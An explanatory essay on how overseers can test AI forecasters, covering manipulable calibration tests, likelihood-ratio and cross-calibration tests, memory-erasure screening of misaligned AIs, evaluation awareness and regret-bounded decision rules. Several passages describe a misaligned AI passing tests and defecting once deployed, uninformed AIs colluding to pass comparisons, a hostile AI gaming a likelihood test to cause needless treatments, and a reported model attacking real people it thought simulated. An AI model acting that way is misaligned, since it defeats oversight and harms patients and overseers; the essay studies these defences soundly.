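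Even an overseer with unlimited data may never see the sequences of outcomes that expose an uninformed forecaster. In the 2009 test these sequences are numerous in a topological sense, so whatever the weather has been so far, it could still continue in a way that leads to rejection. But Olszewski and Sandroni show in *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests* that such sequences can still have almost no probability. For any prior over outcomes and any test that passes a forecaster who reports the true probabilities, an uninformed forecaster who knows the prior and the test can pass with high probability on a set of sequences whose prior probability is as close to 1 as the forecaster likes. An overseer whose prior is roughly right should therefore expect the uninformed forecaster to pass.

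### Excluding some models

An overseer who knows something about the process can rule out some models and require only that the test pass the others. This can work if the excluded models are the ones an uninformed forecaster would use to hide their ignorance.

For example, suppose the overseer knows that the chance of rain is 80% on some days and 20% on the others, but doesn't know which days are which. If all patterns are equally likely, each day is a fair coin toss to someone who doesn't know the pattern. The overseer uses a fair coin toss for each day as the benchmark, and passes a forecaster who gave the observed weather over 50 days at least ten times the probability that the benchmark gave it. A forecaster who knows the pattern passes if the more likely weather occurs on at least 35 of the 50 days, which happens about 97% of the time.

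An uninformed forecaster does much worse. If the weather is a series of fair coin tosses, the ratio of the forecaster's probability to the benchmark's has an expected value of 1, whatever the forecasts are. The chance that the ratio reaches ten, and the forecaster passes, is therefore at most 10%. Since fair tosses make every pattern equally likely, this chance is also the forecaster's average chance of passing across all patterns. So for every strategy, there is at least one pattern against which it passes no more than 10% of the time.

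The test works because fair coin tosses are not admissible. If they were, someone could truthfully forecast 50% every day, get a ratio of exactly 1, and fail. Olszewski and Sandroni use the same kind of comparison for a much larger set of models, excluding only those whose forecasts are close to 50% too often.

Pomatto worked out exactly which sets of admissible models can be tested within a finite time. Take a prior over the admissible models and average them, just as averaging over patterns gave fair coin tosses. The average is another model, Q. Its distance from a model P is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event:

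‖P − Q‖ = sup |P(E) − Q(E)|

The distance is 0 if the models are identical and 1 if they disagree completely. A set is *testable*, with error probabilities as small as the overseer likes, if and only if some choice of prior puts Q at a distance as close to 1 as desired from every admissible model. In that case, a *likelihood-ratio test* is enough. It passes an admissible model if that model gave the observed outcomes a higher probability than Q did. Pomatto also shows that, for any fixed number of observations and any required probability of passing the true model, no test gives an uninformed forecaster a lower guaranteed chance of passing than the best likelihood-ratio test, which may need a different threshold for each model.

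One testable set consists of independent draws with fixed but unknown odds. The natural benchmark is an observer who starts with a uniform prior over the odds and learns from the record. Suppose it rains on exactly 5,000 of 10,000 days. A forecaster who said 50% every day gave that record about 80 times the probability the benchmark did, which is good evidence that the forecaster knew the odds. But by then the overseer no longer needs the forecaster, because the record alone is enough to estimate the odds to within about a percentage point.

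The set stops being testable in finite time if forecasters may also submit the benchmark's own model, which amounts to saying "the odds are fixed, I don't know them, and I'll learn as I go". Models like this, in which the order of past outcomes carries no information, are called exchangeable. Any mixture of exchangeable models is also exchangeable, so the impossibility theorem applies. Pomatto, Sandroni and Shmaya found in 2014 that even these models are testable if the overseer does not require a verdict in finite time.

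Other testable sets are much larger. Pomatto proves that the overseer can test Markov models, in which tomorrow's odds depend only on today's outcome. In 2010, Al-Najjar, Sandroni and co-authors had already shown that the overseer can test a set containing all Markov models and all deterministic sequences. This set consists of models with features that an observer could learn from the data and use for prediction.

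An overseer who already has a roughly correct model is in a worse position. Economists sometimes represent such an overseer as considering every model within a certain statistical distance of a baseline. Pomatto proves that this set of models is not testable if it includes the baseline, because an average of models close to the baseline is also close to the baseline. A hospital that already has decent estimates and wants to know whether an AI can improve on them may usually be in this position. To use a likelihood-ratio test, the hospital would have to rule out in advance that the truth is close to what it already believes.

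Even in a testable set, an uninformed forecaster might pass, because the definition guarantees only that every strategy fails under some admissible model, which may not be the true one. Pomatto argues that such a test can still deter frauds, because a forecaster who judges the test by its worst case will refuse to take it if the penalty for failing is large enough. This argument is less convincing for an AI that is willing to gamble, or that a developer can enter for the test again.

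### Relying on a prior

In Stewart's test, the overseer has a prior over all models, rather than excluding some, and accepts that a truthful forecaster may fail in cases that the prior makes unlikely. Each day the overseer uses the weather so far to update the prior, then makes a forecast to compare with the AI's. The AI passes if its likelihood eventually stays above the overseer's by some margin and the sum of the squared differences between the two sets of forecasts grows without limit.

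Without the condition on differences, a fraud could take one small gamble and then copy the overseer. Suppose the overseer gives a 50% chance of rain on the first day and the AI gives 60%. If it rains, the AI's likelihood is 1.2 times the overseer's, and the AI could keep that lead forever by copying the overseer's forecasts from then on. Stewart's condition requires the AI to keep disagreeing, and someone who knows no more than the overseer will eventually lose by disagreeing.

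An uninformed forecaster passes this test with probability zero under the overseer's prior, even if it knows that prior. A truthful forecaster passes unless the overseer's own forecasts approach the true probabilities so quickly that the sum of squared differences between them stays finite. In that case the overseer has little to gain from the forecaster.

That result is about as good as one could want, but it depends on an endless record and a prior that the overseer is willing to trust. If the overseer's forecasts are always a little too high, an AI that knows only this can pass by lowering them slightly. It would be better informed than the overseer but might know very little about the weather.

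### Comparing forecasters with one another

An overseer without a good benchmark could use a second forecaster as one. Al-Najjar and Weinstein proposed in 2008 comparing the likelihoods of two forecasters, at least one of whom is informed. If one of them reports the truth, the other has at most a 10% chance of finishing with ten times the likelihood, by the same reasoning as for the coin-toss benchmark. As Stewart explains, the uninformed forecaster can't predict what the informed one will say, and can pass only by making nearly the same forecasts. In *On comparison of experts* (2019), Kavaler and Smorodinsky set out two natural requirements for ranking two forecasters and found that these lead almost inevitably to a similar comparison of likelihoods.

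Feinberg and Stewart's *cross-calibration* test, also from 2008, checks each forecaster's calibration separately for each forecast that the others made. Suppose the chance of rain alternates between 90% and 10%. One forecaster knows this, while the other says 50% every day and is calibrated. The overseer splits the second forecaster's record by what the first one said, and finds that it rained on 90% of the days in one group and 10% in the other. Both are far from 50%, so the second forecaster fails. Feinberg and Stewart proved that an informed forecaster passes whatever the others do, and that uninformed forecasters tested alongside an informed one fail for all but a topologically small set of true models.

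If none of the forecasters is informed, they can defeat these comparisons by colluding. Two AIs that make identical forecasts always assign the same likelihood to the outcomes, and splitting one's record by the other's forecasts changes nothing. If they run a calibration strategy with the same random numbers, both will pass the cross-calibration test. Two copies of one AI might do this without exchanging a message. The overseer can't treat agreement as a sign of fraud, since two forecasters who know the truth will also agree. Feinberg and Stewart found a variant of the test that several uninformed forecasters cannot manipulate together, but some informed forecasters fail it.

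So the overseer needs at least one informed, honest forecaster, but doesn't need to know which one it is. It is hard to be confident that even one forecaster is both informed and honest when the AIs come from the same developer or were trained on much the same data.

### Paying for knowledge

The overseer could also offer a reward and let uninformed forecasters drop out, but this doesn't remove the problem with mixtures. Babaioff and co-authors found in 2011, according to Pomatto, that payments can separate informed from uninformed forecasters only if the set of possible true models is not convex.

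Whitmeyer and Zhang are more optimistic in *Redeeming Falsifiability?* (2023). In their model, a tester pays an expert according to how well the expert's theory performs. They argue that if an informed expert can acquire more information, requiring theories to be falsifiable does help to identify worthless ones. For this to work with an AI, the AI has to want the payment and bear the cost of acquiring information. In practice, its developer pays for the computing, and it is unclear what would count as paying the AI.

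Fortnow and Vohra obtained other positive results by limiting the computing power of the uninformed forecaster. That limit might suit a test of human experts, but overseers usually consult an AI because it can compute more than they can.

### Hiding the test

A forecaster needs to know the test to prepare for it, so the overseer might choose among several tests at random. This doesn't help if the AI knows the odds of each test, because the minimax argument also applies to a random test. Keeping the odds secret can help. Olszewski and Sandroni give a two-day example in which a test must give a forecaster who reports the true probabilities at least a 3/8 chance of passing. An uninformed forecaster who anticipates the test can secure a chance close to 3/8, but a tester who anticipates the forecaster's strategy can hold that chance to 2/8. Neither has a strategy that is best against the other,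 so the outcome depends on who better predicts the other's choice.

An overseer could instead hide from the AI whether it is being tested. *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) applies this idea to an AI that may be misaligned rather than ignorant. The AI knows which of two actions the overseer would prefer, and the overseer wants to know whether it will choose that action when it is not being tested. The overseer runs N tests, erases the AI's memory after each one, and deploys the AI only if it chose the preferred action every time. The overseer can erase its memory by starting every task from the same saved state.

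A misaligned AI that recognises tests will behave well in all of them and then do as it likes. If it can't tell tests from real tasks, it has to choose the good action with the same probability, p, in both. Suppose it gains R from a bad action once deployed, loses 1 from a good one, and gets nothing if the overseer never deploys it. Its expected payoff is

pᴺ × (R(1 − p) − p)

which is largest when p = N/(N + 1) × R/(R + 1). The AI wants a clean record, but a clean record is worthless to it if it never takes the bad action. Here are the results for R = 9, an AI with a strong interest in being deployed.

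| Tests | Probability of the good action in each | Chance of deployment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 45% |
| 10 | 82% | 13% |
| 50 | 88% | 0.2% |

Adding more tests makes the misaligned AI behave better in each one, but still lowers its chance of passing them all. An aligned AI always passes. The overseer must be able to recognise a bad action after seeing it in a test, which may be difficult when the task is to give a forecast or a plan.

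Chen and colleagues also consider an AI that gets clues about whether a task is real. They prove that with enough tests, the overseer can catch a misaligned AI almost every time, as long as every possible clue has a fixed minimum chance of appearing in each test. If the AI behaved too well after every clue, it would lose from being deployed, so there must be some clue after which it takes the bad action with a probability of at least 1/(R + 1). Sooner or later, that clue will come up in a test. If R = 1 and every clue has at least a 5% chance of appearing in each test, the AI has less than a 1% chance of surviving 200 tests. If the minimum is 0.1%, its chance of surviving is about 90%. A clue that appears only in real tasks makes the tests useless, because the AI can wait for it before taking the bad action.

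Instead of erasing the AI's memory, the overseer could keep it uncertain by randomizing the number of tests, so that even an AI that remembers every task doesn't know when the real one will come. But then the overseer must commit to the random number and sometimes deploy an AI after few tests or none. Chen and colleagues show that without such a commitment, tests of an AI with perfect recall are worthless. Screening with memory erasure works even if the overseer can't commit.

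### Can current AI systems tell when they are in a test?

In December 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, which includes results from its tests of unreleased models. In 96% of episodes in one of these tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). An overseer who tests this model should assume that it will consider whether it is being tested.

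But an AI can suspect that it is in a test without being able to tell. The AI in Chen and colleagues' model understands the whole arrangement and knows at every step that it may be in a test, and the screening still works. The 96% figure for Mythos 5.2 covers only tests, so it doesn't show whether the model can tell them from real tasks. If Mythos 5.2 also considers the possibility of a test in 96% of real tasks, the thought doesn't help it identify which kind of task it has. If it does so in only 2% of real tasks, the absence of the thought is a strong clue that the task is real.

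The screening might still work even if the model has a strong clue that it is being tested. If the model really didn't suspect a test in the other 4% of episodes, then a model that misbehaved whenever it didn't suspect one would do so in about one test in 25, and would have less than a 2% chance of getting through 100 tests. This reasoning fails if the model notices something more specific that never occurs in tests, or if the count missed some of its suspicions.

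There is also evidence that models can be wrong about what is real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines an incident in which Mythos 5, an earlier model, tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the cybersecurity evaluation it was taking. In simulations of the incident, the model frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid justifications. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. By contrast, the misaligned AI that Chen and colleagues assume behaves well when it suspects a test. A model that behaves worse when it thinks nothing is at stake may fail tests that it would have passed if it had believed they were real, and it may do real damage when it mistakes a real task for a test.

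To interpret the 96%, an overseer would need to know how suspicion changes what the model does. Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2 come closer to measuring this. They used readouts of the model's internal states and linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic says little or nothing about whether that awareness made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

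## Can a test let false models through only when they do no harm?

Echenique and Shmaya designed their test to prevent harm, not to expose forecasters who know nothing. An AI that knows the overseer's default model can pass the test by repeating that model, even if it knows nothing about the data. The overseer then keeps acting exactly as before.

### What the test guarantees

Let π be the default model and ν the model that the AI offers. In each period the overseer chooses an action, and the payoff depends on that action and on the outcome. A payoff one period later is worth δ times as much, where the *discount factor* δ is slightly below 1. According to Olszewski and Peski, the test gives its verdict only "at infinity", after the whole endless record, and has two properties:

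- If ν is true, it passes with probability 1.
- Given that ν passes, the expected payoff from best responses to ν is at least as high as from best responses to π. The expectation uses the probabilities in π, and the comparison holds in the limit as δ approaches 1.

The test uses the likelihood ratio R, the probability that π gave to the outcomes so far divided by the probability that ν gave to them. As Stewart summarises the result, a false model can harm a patient overseer only if R has no upper limit. The test therefore rejects ν in that case and passes it otherwise.

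Suppose the doctor's default gives every patient a 40% chance of needing treatment, so the doctor treats nobody. Suppose also that the default is true, and the AI says 60% for every patient. A doctor who believed the AI would treat everyone, at an expected loss of 0.2 per patient. Each patient who needs treatment multiplies R by 0.4/0.6, or two thirds, and each patient who does not multiplies it by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. After 100 patients, of whom 40 needed treatment, R is 1.5²⁰, about 3,300. R keeps growing, so the model fails.

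A model that predicts 45% for every patient fails the test in the same way, but more slowly. It would have done no harm, because the doctor does not treat patients when the prediction is 45%. The test can therefore reject harmless false models, and the guarantee covers only models that pass.

### Why it works

Olszewski and Peski name Lebesgue's decomposition theorem as the main tool in the proof. The argument below is a reconstruction from that theorem and a second one, on the merging of forecasts.

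Suppose first that ν is true. If the AI gives a patient an 80% chance of needing treatment and the default gives 40%, R halves if the patient needs treatment and triples if not. On average, R is multiplied by 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 3 = 1. This average is the same for any pair of forecasts, unless the default allows outcomes that ν rules out, in which case it is lower. So R behaves like the wealth of a gambler who makes fair bets and cannot go into debt. Such wealth settles to a finite limit with probability 1, so R has no chance of growing without bound, and a true model passes.

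It is harder to show that a false model does no harm if it passes. Suppose the doctor's default gives equal probability to two possibilities, that 40% of patients need treatment or that 20% do. In the AI's model, the figure is 40%. If the true figure is 20%, the AI's likelihood keeps shrinking relative to the default's, and R grows without limit. If the true figure is 40%, R approaches one half, because the default put half its weight on the AI's model and the other half becomes negligible. The AI passes, but by then the doctor has learned from the record that the figure is 40%, so the default's forecast is almost the same as the AI's.

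Lebesgue's theorem divides the infinite records in this way for any two models π and ν. The first group, which has a total probability of zero under ν, includes records such as those with a frequency of 20%. The test rejects ν on the records in this group. Within the second group, any event that has probability zero under ν also has probability zero under π. This means that π is *absolutely continuous* with respect to ν on that group.

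Blackwell and Dubins proved in 1962 that if a true model is absolutely continuous with respect to a second model, the second model's predictions will approach those of the true one. This convergence is called merging. *Merging and Testing Opinions* (Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni, 2014) explains that the two models come to agree about events that depend on the whole future as well as about the next outcome. The paper also shows that absolute continuity is essentially necessary for merging.

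If π is true and ν passes the test, the forecasts of ν eventually come close to those of π. The best response to ν is then nearly optimal under π, so the overseer loses almost nothing per period by using ν. As δ approaches 1, later periods make up nearly all of the total payoff, so the early losses become negligible.

Kavaler and Smorodinsky (2019), in *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts*, reach the same division by comparing two forecasters. They rank the forecasters by their likelihoods and show that the ranking is sure to identify the correct one if the two models are *mutually singular*, which means that each gives probability 1 to a set of records to which the other gives probability 0. For example, a model that always forecasts 40% and one that always forecasts 60% are mutually singular. They also show that no test can guarantee this when the models are not mutually singular, so an overseer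 cannot always be sure which forecaster is better. An overseer who cares only about payoffs still loses little, because the record fails to separate the models only where their forecasts converge.

There is one more kind of record, on which R shrinks towards zero because the AI keeps predicting better than the default. The AI passes the test on these records, but π gives them a total probability of zero, so what happens to the overseer on them doesn't affect the expected payoff under π.

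### Losses before the forecasts merge

Suppose the default is true, and the AI's model gives a probability of 90% for each of the first thousand patients, then matches the default for everyone after that. The doctor treats all thousand at an expected loss of 0.2 each, or 200 in total. By then R typically has more than 300 digits. But the model still passes, because R stays constant from then on and so does not grow without limit.

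The theorem permits this because it gives early periods almost no weight when δ is close to 1. If the weights on all periods add up to 1, the first thousand have a combined weight of 1 − δ¹⁰⁰⁰, which is 63% for δ = 0.999, 10% for δ = 0.9999 and 1% for δ = 0.99999. As δ approaches 1, this weight approaches zero, and so does the weight of the first billion periods. The theorem therefore offers little assurance to a hospital that expects to use a model for five years.

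The merging theorem doesn't bound how long merging takes either. Kavaler and Smorodinsky give a partial answer by showing that comparing likelihoods only over periods when the two forecasts differ clearly gives the correct verdict with high probability within a fixed number of such periods, whatever the underlying probabilities are. A false model can therefore differ clearly from a true default only a limited number of times before the comparison is likely to reject it, although those occasions may be years apart.

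### A finite version of the test

An overseer can get a guarantee with numbers in it by setting a limit on the ratio in advance. The rule below illustrates this, and is not Echenique and Shmaya's theorem. In each round the overseer acts on a blended model, ν′, whose forecast is nine parts the AI's and one part the default's:

ν′ = 0.9ν + 0.1π

If the AI's probability is 80% and the default's is 40%, the blend's is 76%. The overseer tracks the likelihoods of π and ν′. As soon as the likelihood of π is more than 100 times that of ν′, the overseer rejects the AI and uses the default from then on.

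The blend limits how much one bad forecast can damage the record. If the AI gives an outcome zero probability and it happens, the likelihood of ν drops to zero. But the blend always gives an outcome at least a tenth of the probability that the default gave it, so the ratio of the default's likelihood to the blend's can grow by at most a factor of ten in one round.

Under this rule, the overseer has at most a 1% chance of ever rejecting a true model, however long the record gets. If ν is true, the ratio of π to ν′ starts at 1, and its expected value never rises. In the example with forecasts of 80% and 40%, it changes on average by a factor of 0.92. *Ville's inequality* states that a quantity like this, which cannot be negative, has at most a 1/c chance of ever reaching c. For example, a gambler who starts with £1, makes only bets that are fair or worse, never borrows, and stops on reaching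 £100 has at most a 1% chance of getting there. If the chance were higher, the gambler's average final wealth would be more than £1, which such bets cannot produce.

The other half of the guarantee uses *log loss*, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that a model gave to what happened. It is zero for an outcome that the model called certain and grows as the outcome becomes more of a surprise. The accumulated log loss of ν′ minus that of π equals the logarithm of the ratio. Before the final round this is at most ln 100, and the final round can add at most ln 10. The AI can therefore cost the overseer at most

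ln 100 + ln 10 ≈ 6.9

in extra log loss. This holds for every sequence of outcomes, and it makes no difference whether the AI is ignorant or hostile.

Log loss is not what the overseer cares about, so the next step is to convert it into payoffs. Suppose π is true and every payoff lies between 0 and 1. In a given round let D be the expected extra log loss from using the blend, which is Σ p ln(p/q) if π gives the outcomes probabilities p and the blend gives them q. *Pinsker's inequality* states that the two models' probabilities for any event then differ by at most √(D/2). An error of that size can make the action that the overseer takes look better than it is by √(D/2), and the default action look worse by the same amount. The expected loss in the round is therefore at most

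2√(D/2) = √(2D)

The values of D add up to at most 6.9 on average, because the total extra log loss never exceeds 6.9. For a fixed total, the sum of the square roots is largest when D is the same in every round, so the expected payoff loss over T rounds is at most √(2 × 6.9 × T). For 10,000 rounds, this bound is about 372, less than 4% of the 10,000 at stake. For a million rounds, it is about 3,700, or 0.4% of the million at stake.

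The doctor can do much better than this bound, which allows for decisions so finely balanced that the smallest error in the forecast changes the action. With a default of 40%, the blend has to reach 50% before the doctor treats anyone, and a forecast that far from the default has a D of at least 0.020. A total D of 6.9 is enough for about 343 such forecasts. So if the default is true, the AI can cause at most 343 needless or risky treatments on average, with a total expected loss of about 69, even if the hospital sees a million patients. The doctor would typically reject the model that predicts 90% for the first thousand patients after seeing about ten of them.

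When the AI is right, this protection leads to some slightly worse decisions. The blend reaches 50% only when the AI's own forecast is at least 51.1%, so the doctor doesn't treat some patients who would have benefited from treatment. The expected loss for each of them is at most 0.022.

Both tests need a record. A contract can sometimes work without one if the AI cares about being paid. Barreras and Riascos (2016), in *Screening of Informed and Uninformed Experts*, credit Echenique and Shmaya with the idea that a false expert may do no harm. They describe how Sandroni turned this idea into contracts in 2014, using scoring rules to give informed experts a reason to tell the truth and uninformed experts a reason to do no harm.

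A simple payment with this effect is the squared error of the default minus the squared error of the AI's forecast. If the default is a 40% chance that the patient needs treatment and the AI forecasts 80%, the AI receives 0.36 − 0.04 = 0.32 if the patient needs treatment and pays 0.64 − 0.16 = 0.48 if not. An AI that knows the probability is 80% expects to earn 0.16. An AI that knows nothing and judges its prospects by the worst case must repeat the default to be sure of losing nothing. This works for a single patient, but not if the AI is willing to pay 0.48 to have the wrong person treated.

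### When the default is wrong

The payoff guarantees so far assume that outcomes follow π. The limit of 6.9 on extra log loss holds without that assumption, but a model can have a lower log loss than the default and still lead to worse decisions.

Kavaler and Smorodinsky give the example of a fair coin that decides whether it rains, with one forecaster who always says 60% and another who always says 10%. Both are wrong, but a comparison of likelihoods rightly favours the first. Suppose now that the doctor's default is 10%, the AI predicts 60%, and 45% of patients really need treatment. The AI is much closer to the truth, and the ratio of its likelihood to the default's grows by a factor of about 1.4 per patient, so it passes the infinite test and is very unlikely to fail the finite one. But 60% is above the treatment threshold, while the true rate and the default are both below it. A doctor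 who accepts the AI therefore treats everyone and loses 0.1 per patient forever. Under π, the expected harm from accepting the AI is still zero in the limit, because π gives no probability to a record in which 45% of patients need treatment.

A hostile AI can exploit this gap. Suppose the default of 40% matches the overall frequency, but the AI can identify exactly which patients need treatment. It can then forecast as follows.

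| Patients | Share | AI's forecast | Change in AI's likelihood relative to the default's | Doctor's payoff relative to the default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Need treatment | 40% | 40% | × 1 | 0 |
| Healthy, first half | 30% | 0% | × 1.67 | 0 |
| Healthy, second half | 30% | 52% | × 0.8 | −1 |

The AI raises its relative likelihood with accurate forecasts for patients whom the doctor would not have treated anyway, and loses only part of that gain with false forecasts for patients whom treatment can only hurt. Each pair of healthy patients, one from each half, multiplies its relative likelihood by 1.33, so it keeps rising even though the doctor treats only people who do not need it, at a loss of 0.3 per patient. If the AI makes the accurate forecasts first, it also passes the finite test.

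It is fair to reply that an overseer has to judge harm by some set of probabilities and has none better than their own. But in both examples the default led to the right decisions and the AI led to worse ones.

The better reply is to choose a broader default. Suppose the overseer has a hundred hypotheses about the process and gives each a weight of 1% in π. The likelihood of π is then always at least a hundredth of the likelihood of each hypothesis. If one of the hypotheses is true, the AI's extra log loss relative to it is at most 6.9 + ln 100, or 11.5, and the bound on the payoff loss over 10,000 rounds rises only from 372 to 480. The infinite test also protects the overseer under every hypothesis with a positive weight. In the first example, a doctor who had given a weight of 1% to the hypothesis that 45% of patients need treatment would have rejected the AI after a few hundred patients.

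The hypotheses can also be about the AI. For example, the doctor could give 1% probability to the hypothesis that patients whom the AI puts at 52% never need treatment, while its other forecasts are sound. As healthy patients accumulated, the default would shift towards this hypothesis and lower its own forecast for these patients. With the mix of patients in the table, the blended forecast for them would fall below 50% after about four needless treatments, and the doctor would stop treating them. The limit on rejecting a true model still holds, because Ville's inequality applies even if the default uses the AI's forecast for a patient, as long as it does not use that patient's outcome.

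But the overseer has to think of the right hypothesis, and an AI that knows the list can look for a harmful pattern that is not on it. No list will cover everything. Stewart proves that, for any model, the true processes that its forecasts have any chance of approaching form a topologically small set. However, every prior gives probability 1 to some topologically small set, so an overseer with good reasons for a default may still be right to rely on it. Those reasons are much weaker against an opponent who chooses the process or the errors. The doctor's own results would have shown the damage in both examples. Rules that compare payoffs directly can bound the loss without relying on π.

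### Overseers with different defaults

Hospitals, regulators and insurers may all have to decide whether to accept the same model, and their defaults will differ. Echenique and Shmaya study a society of such decision makers, each using a conservative test. They find pathological versions of the test under which the society collectively rejects most theories, true or false.

This can happen even when each member is certain to pass a true model, as the following example, which is not theirs, shows. Suppose a society accepts a model only if every member does, and the true model is a fair coin toss on each of ten days. There are 1,024 possible sequences, and each of the society's 1,024 members is sure of a different one. Whatever happens, one member's default will have predicted all ten days perfectly. That default has 1,024 times the likelihood of the true model, so if members reject at a ratio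 of 100, that member will reject the true model. Some member is therefore certain to reject it, though each has less than a 0.1% chance of being the one who does.

The same thing can happen with infinite records, even though each member's chance of rejecting a true model is zero. There are uncountably many infinite sequences, so a society with one member for each can always contain someone whose default was perfect. A society with countably many members avoids this problem, because countably many events of probability zero still have a combined probability of zero.

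Echenique and Shmaya also find well-behaved versions of the test, under which the society collectively accepts true theories and rejects false ones. Different versions are possible because the two guarantees don't settle every verdict. If both π and ν assign probability zero to a set of records, a member can pass or reject ν on those records without affecting either guarantee. The choice doesn't matter to that member, but it can matter to the society, because another member may expect records that the first considers impossible.

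When it works, such a society can reject models that most of its members would accept. If the true process is one member's default, and the AI's model is mutually singular with it, that member will reject the model with probability 1, even if everyone else has a bad default. Nobody needs to know in advance which member has the correct default.

In the finite version, members can keep this advantage without rejecting too many true models by raising their thresholds. If each of a hundred members rejects a model only at a ratio of 10,000, each has at most a 0.01% chance of ever rejecting a true model, and the chance that any of them does is at most 1%. The extra log loss that each member risks rises to 11.5. A member whose default is true therefore has the same bound of 480 over 10,000 rounds as an overseer with a hundred equally weighted hypotheses. With a million members, the bound would be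 only about 644. The 1,024 members who each bet on a single sequence would need a threshold of 102,400, which none of them could reach in ten days against a fair coin.

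## Can the loss be bounded whatever the truth turns out to be?

An overseer can combine the default with the AI's model in a way that limits the loss on every sequence of outcomes, even if both are wrong. The simplest way is to average them. The doctor starts with half the weight on the default π and half on the AI's model ν, then updates the weights by Bayes' rule as patients' results come in. The resulting *mixture* gives every sequence of outcomes at least half the probability that π or ν gives it. Its total log loss therefore never exceeds that of either model by more than ln 2, or about 0.69, however many patients the doctor sees.

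Suppose the default forecasts 40% for every patient and the AI forecasts 80%. The mixture's first forecast is 60%, so the doctor treats the first patient. If that patient turns out healthy, the weights become 75% for the default and 25% for the AI, because the default gave this outcome a probability of 60% and the AI gave it 20%. The next forecast is 50%. After a second healthy patient, the weights are 90% and 10%, the forecast is 44%, and the doctor stops treating.

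The weights can start out unequal. If a model starts with weight p, the mixture's log loss exceeds that model's by at most ln(1/p). If a doctor gives the default 99% of the weight and the AI 1%, the mixture's log loss exceeds the default's by at most 0.01 and the AI's by at most 4.6.

These bounds are still on log loss, not on payoffs. In the earlier example, 45% of patients need treatment, the default forecasts 10% and the AI forecasts 60%. The mixture shifts its weight to the AI, so the doctor treats everyone and loses 0.1 per patient. *Soft-Bayes* (2019) sets the harder target of doing nearly as well as the best fixed combination of the models. Here that combination is 30% default and 70% AI, which forecasts exactly 45%, so a doctor who used it would not treat. But this doesn't help against the hostile AI that forecast 52% for patients who certainly did not need treatment, because its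 other forecasts were so accurate that the best combination gives it all the weight.

### Choosing between two advisers

To limit the loss in payoffs, the overseer can treat the default and the AI as two advisers that each recommend an action, and score them by the payoffs of their recommendations. As Olszewski and Peski recount, James Hannan proved in 1957 that a decision maker with a finite number of advisers can earn, in the long run, an average payoff as high as the best adviser would have provided.

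Following whichever adviser has the better record doesn't achieve this. Suppose the two disagree about every patient, and whichever one the doctor follows is wrong each time. The doctor is then never right, although one of the advisers must have been right at least half the time. As in the calibration theorems, the solution is to choose at random.

The standard method is the *exponential-weights* algorithm. Let G be the AI's lead, which is the total payoff from its recommendations so far minus the total payoff from the default's. The doctor follows the AI with probability

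1/(1 + e^(−ηG))

where η sets how fast the doctor learns. For 10,000 patients a good choice is η = 0.0235. The doctor then follows the AI half the time at first, 91% of the time if it leads by 100, and 9% of the time if it trails by 100.

To see why this works, give each adviser a weight of e^(−ηL), where L is its total loss, and follow each with a probability proportional to its weight. If the doctor's expected loss in a round is ℓ, the total weight after that round is at most e^(−ηℓ + η²/8) times what it was before. The total weight starts at 2 and can never be less than the weight of the better adviser. A large loss for the doctor would shrink the total weight a lot, so it is possible only if both advisers have also done badly. Taking logarithms shows that after T rounds the doctor has lost at most

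ln 2/η + ηT/8

more than the better adviser. This difference is called *regret*. The best choice of η makes the two terms equal, and the bound becomes √((T/2) ln 2). For 10,000 rounds with losses between 0 and 1, that is about 59. The doctor's payoffs range from −1 to 1, but for any one patient treating and not treating differ by exactly 1. The proof needs no more than that, so the bound of 59 applies to the doctor as well. With several AIs the bound grows only slowly. Blum and Mansour give it as being of order √(T log N) for N advisers.

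No rule can do much better. Suppose a fair coin decides which of the two advisers is right about each patient. On average, any rule will then be right for 5,000 of 10,000 patients, while the adviser who turns out to have the better record will be right for about 5,040. So no rule can guarantee a regret below about 40.

If a doctor relied on log loss, the previous section's hostile AI would have caused a loss of 0.3 per patient, or 3,000 over 10,000 patients. Under exponential weights, each needless treatment the AI recommends lowers the probability that the doctor follows it again, so the expected total loss is about 30.

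*Efficient and Optimal Fixed-Time Regret with Two Experts* (2022) states explicitly that this guarantee holds even against an opponent who knows the rule, provided that the opponent cannot predict the doctor's random draws. The guarantee also requires that the doctor learn how well both recommendations would have done, including the one not followed, and that the loss from any single decision not exceed a fixed amount.

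### Losing almost nothing relative to the default

A regret of 59 in 10,000 rounds is small, but an overseer may not want to fall even that far behind a default that already worked. Exponential weights can fall behind in this way even when there is nothing to gain. *Regret to the best vs. regret to the average* (Even-Dar, Kearns and colleagues, 2008) describes two advisers who take turns being right. Each time one is right, the algorithm gives it slightly more weight, just before it is wrong. After 10,000 rounds each adviser has 5,000 successes, but the algorithm has about 29 fewer.

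This weakness provably affects every algorithm that uses only the difference between the advisers' totals. In the worst case, the product of such an algorithm's regret to the better adviser and its regret to the average of the two is at least of order T, so if one regret is very small, the other must be very large.

Their algorithm D-Prod gets around this limit. *Exploiting easy data in online optimization*, by Sani, Neu and Lazaric, adapts it into (A,B)-Prod, a simple method for two advisers. The default's weight stays at 1 − η. The AI's weight starts at η, and after each round the overseer multiplies it by 1 + ηδ, where δ is the amount by which the AI's recommendation beat the default's. The overseer follows the AI with a probability equal to the AI's share of the total weight.

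If the AI is right once and wrong once, its weight is multiplied by (1 + η)(1 − η) = 1 − η², which is slightly less than 1. An AI that takes turns with the default at being right therefore loses influence, but with exponential weights, one success and one failure cancel exactly.

The loss is bounded because the default's weight is fixed at 1 − η. In each round the total weight is multiplied by 1 + ηg, which is at most e^(ηg), where g is the overseer's expected gain over the default in that round. The total weight starts at 1 and never falls below the default's 1 − η, so the overseer's gains over the default must add up to at least ln(1 − η)/η. For η up to one half, the overseer therefore loses at most 2 ln 2, or about 1.4, relative to the default, however long the process lasts.

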